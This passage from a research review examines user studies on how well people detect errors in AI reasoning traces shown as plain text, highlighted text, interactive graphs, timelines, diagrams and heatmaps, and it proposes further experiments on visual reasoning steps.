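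The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" to some traces and "perhaps" to others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of those with the original wording and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages must include the intact traces, because the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the drop was largest for omissions, so a confident tone probably hid some real errors.

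Every participant saw a photograph, which was part of the question rather than a step in the reasoning trace. Park and colleagues suspect that visual context makes flawed reasoning more persuasive. No group read the same reasoning without the photograph, so the experiment doesn't test this.

### Highlighted text

Colouring a written trace is a simple way to make it more visual. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), short for Highlighted Chain of Thought, a model first repeats the question with tags around the important facts. It then writes its solution with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can follow a number in the solution back to its place in the question.

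The tags also made the models more accurate. Across GPT-4o and four Gemini and Llama models of the same period, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on average in arithmetic, question answering, logic and long problems. It rose by 11.4 points on puzzles and mathematics problems altered so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Some of the benefit depended little on tagging the right things, since accuracy was still 1.2 points higher than with ordinary written reasoning when the researchers scrambled the tags in the worked examples.

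To test whether the colours help people, Nguyen and colleagues had 63 students check ten solutions each, with at most two minutes per solution. Half of the solutions in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same solutions with the tags removed.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
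| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| *A* + *C* − 1 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but readers who saw them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. They also did better on right answers, though that gain could easily be chance. If the two groups were about the same size, the gain is less than one standard error, while the increase in accepted wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors.

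Nguyen and colleagues report the two rates separately and warn that averaging them would mislead. They also estimate that highlights would improve readers' overall accuracy on real datasets, because models are usually right. By the formula above, that holds once more than about 75% of the answers are right:

$$5.7\,p > 17.4\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.75$$

If 90% of the answers were correct, readers with highlights would judge 81.5% of all answers correctly, compared with 78.2% for readers without them. But for every 1,000 answers, readers with highlights would also accept about 45 wrong ones, compared with 28 for the other group. Someone who accepted every answer would score higher than either group without catching any errors, which is a good reason not to treat overall accuracy as the goal of checking.

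A likely explanation is that a matching colour only helps the reader check whether a number was copied correctly, which is easier than judging whether the solution is right. If the number 48 has the same colour in the question and in the solution, the model may still have added where it should have multiplied. A reader in a hurry could easily mistake the match for a check of the calculation.

### Diagrams and interactive traces

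Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that a more visual format helped people catch errors. They presented each solution to a set of school mathematics problems in four formats: plain text, text that readers step through, lines of code, and a graph in which arrows connect the quantities. The last three formats were interactive, and they also included a summary of the problem and gave each variable its own colour. Each of 125 students judged ten solutions in one format and named the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

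| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group scored. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover nine types of error without tiring the participants. But each participant saw only one correct solution, so the study barely tested whether people accept correct solutions.

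Even so, the results show that the graph group caught more of the wrong solutions than the text group did. With *p* at 0.1, the formula implies that the graph group caught at least 84.0% of them, the minimum if it accepted every right solution. The text group caught at most 81.7%, the maximum if it rejected every right solution. The graph group was also better at naming the faulty step, and rejecting every solution would not have helped with that.

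It is less clear that the graph itself caused the improvement. The differences among the three interactive formats weren't statistically significant, and all three had features that the plain text lacked. The improvement may have come from seeing one step at a time or having a summary of the problem alongside. The paper also gives the same test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, for locating the error and for response time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The differences in response time between individual formats weren't significant.

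These students did better with coloured variables, while students who saw highlights in the previous study did worse on wrong answers. The studies differed in several ways, including that Zhou and colleagues set no time limit for each solution. Also, someone who has just found errors in eight solutions will probably look hard for one in the ninth, but readers of a system that is usually right don't get that warning.

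Making a trace easier to use doesn't necessarily make readers better at judging it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solution into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, premises and result. Users could click a step to see which others it relied on, or correct a single step and have the model redo the rest. Each of 80 participants judged four solutions, two right and two wrong.

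Participants rated the new format as easier to use than ordinary written reasoning (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly with the new format and 68% with the ordinary one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Someone who accepted every solution would have been right 50% of the time.

Schröppel doesn't report right and wrong answers separately, but the analysis of corrections covers only participants who recognized at least one mistake. These were 13 of the 37 people with the new format (35%) and 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one (56%). A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is suggestive at best. If the difference is real, the format that people found more useful made them miss more errors, possibly because the new traces were about three times as long.

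*ReTrace* also shows a gap between understanding a trace and judging its answer. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a second AI model to divide long traces from DeepSeek-R1 into phases, such as defining the problem and double-checking. They displayed the phases as a timeline or as nested blocks that open when clicked. The 18 participants summarized the model's strategy better with either display than with raw text, and 17 preferred one of the displays. The nested blocks also significantly reduced the effort participants reported.

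Participants judged the answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 of 18 with the blocks and 16 of 18 with the timeline. The three problems were easy enough to solve without the trace. In one, a woman sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The study could therefore hardly show an improvement in judging answers, and its findings are about comprehension.

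A diagram can also introduce mistakes. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, which draws a trace as a row of circles, marks suspected errors in red and uses arcs to show which later steps they affect. Its automatic detector found 80.1% of the errors that human annotators had identified, but its precision was only 30.6%, so most of the steps it marked had nothing wrong with them. The designers accepted this because they considered a false alarm less harmful than a missed error. Sixteen participants rated the system highly, including 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. No comparison group read the traces as plain text, so the ratings can't show whether the diagram helped people find more errors. Some participants complained that they couldn't tell which steps were connected when a trace had many cross-links.

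### Which step led to which

These diagrams connect steps that look like premises and conclusions to someone reading the text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can identify which earlier sentences a model's later sentences depend on. They deleted one sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, kept everything else, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning, the original had depended on the deleted sentence.

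Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about these dependencies. Each question showed the trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote instead. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science, frequent use of AI, and spending longer on a question made no difference.

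One problem is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began working out something else first. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres.

This example also shows that the test is narrow. The distance is in the original question too, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. As with deleted pictures, a model may use a step without needing it. A deletion can also change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. The result is good evidence that people can't tell by reading which earlier sentence prompted a later one. The study didn't test whether people can find mistakes, since both models had solved all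 the problems correctly.

Participants were often wrong even when many of them agreed. On half of the questions, at least 50% chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right only about 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B, which is slightly worse than guessing. A diagram with arrows based on what the text seems to say could make such misreadings look authoritative.

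### Heatmaps and other visual explanations

The first studies of how people use pictures from AI systems looked at image classifiers, mostly before models could include pictures in their reasoning steps. *HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest of the older studies covered here, had nearly 1,000 participants. It tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM heatmaps and two methods that point to parts of a photograph resembling stored examples, or prototypes. The explanations made people trust the classifier's predictions, even wrong ones, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell which predictions were right.

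*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of *HIVE*. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people do inconsistently. *HIVE* also showed the prototypes for each class separately and hid how strongly each one matched, although the classifiers use both kinds of information. These criticisms of the prototype results are fair, but most don't apply to the heatmap results, because heatmaps don't use prototypes.

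Pictures compare better with fluent text. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes an experiment in which clinicians received an AI system's advice with a written explanation, a heatmap or both. Written explanations alone led to severe overreliance, meaning that clinicians followed advice they should have rejected, but text could be useful when combined with a heatmap. Explanations were most useful when their quality matched that of the advice, so that good advice came with a correct explanation and bad advice with an incorrect one. People checking the advice need that match because they may otherwise reject a right answer that was explained with wrong steps, or accept a wrong answer because its explanation looks sound.

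Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also found less overreliance with highlights than with written explanations, on both medium and hard tasks. They had predicted this because highlights are easier to take in and so make checking less work. Highlights were used differently in the study of highlighted solutions, whose results seem to contradict these. Here, they replaced a written explanation and were easier to check. With the coloured solutions, readers still had to check every line of the text, and the colours may have made them think they didn't need to.

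Extra information can also make people more decisive without making them more accurate. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports a three-stage experiment that tested quality scores meant to put vision-language models' explanations in context. In one version with 300 judgements, 65.3% of responses were "unsure" after the first stage and only 5.0% after the last. Of the remaining responses, 67.3% were correct after the first stage and 63.5% after the last. People probably made up their minds about the easiest cases first, which may explain part of the decline in accuracy.

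### The missing comparisons

None of these experiments compared people reading a trace that included crops, drawings or generated pictures with people reading the same trace without them. Another program drew the graphs and timelines afterwards from written traces, to help readers. The heatmaps explain an answer but are not part of the trace. These results can suggest how people respond to visual material, but they cannot show whether a visual step in the trace helps anyone catch a wrong answer.

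An experiment on crops could use questions about small objects in large photographs. Every participant would see the photograph, the question and the model's answer. One group would see only these, and the others would also see the written reasoning, the crops, or both. About half of the answers would be wrong. The errors would be the model's own, because planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. The researchers would then report how often each group accepted right answers and detected wrong ones.

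The studies of highlights and interactive formats used plain written reasoning as their baseline, rather than the answer alone, so they can't show whether written reasoning is better than none. If plain text makes readers accept more wrong answers, as it did for the clinicians, readers could do better with one of these formats than with plain text and still do worse than with only the answer.

It would also help to know how people respond to pictures that the model didn't use. Researchers could use the replacement experiments described earlier to find crops that made no difference to the answer, then show readers some of these alongside crops that mattered, without saying which were which. An unused crop might falsely reassure people, but it might also direct them to the part of the photograph where they can check the answer themselves.

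Most studies of written traces used school arithmetic, which adults can do unaided, so an adult reader has little need of the trace. None of the studies covers a case like the generated view of a room from its far door, where the reader would depend most on the picture.
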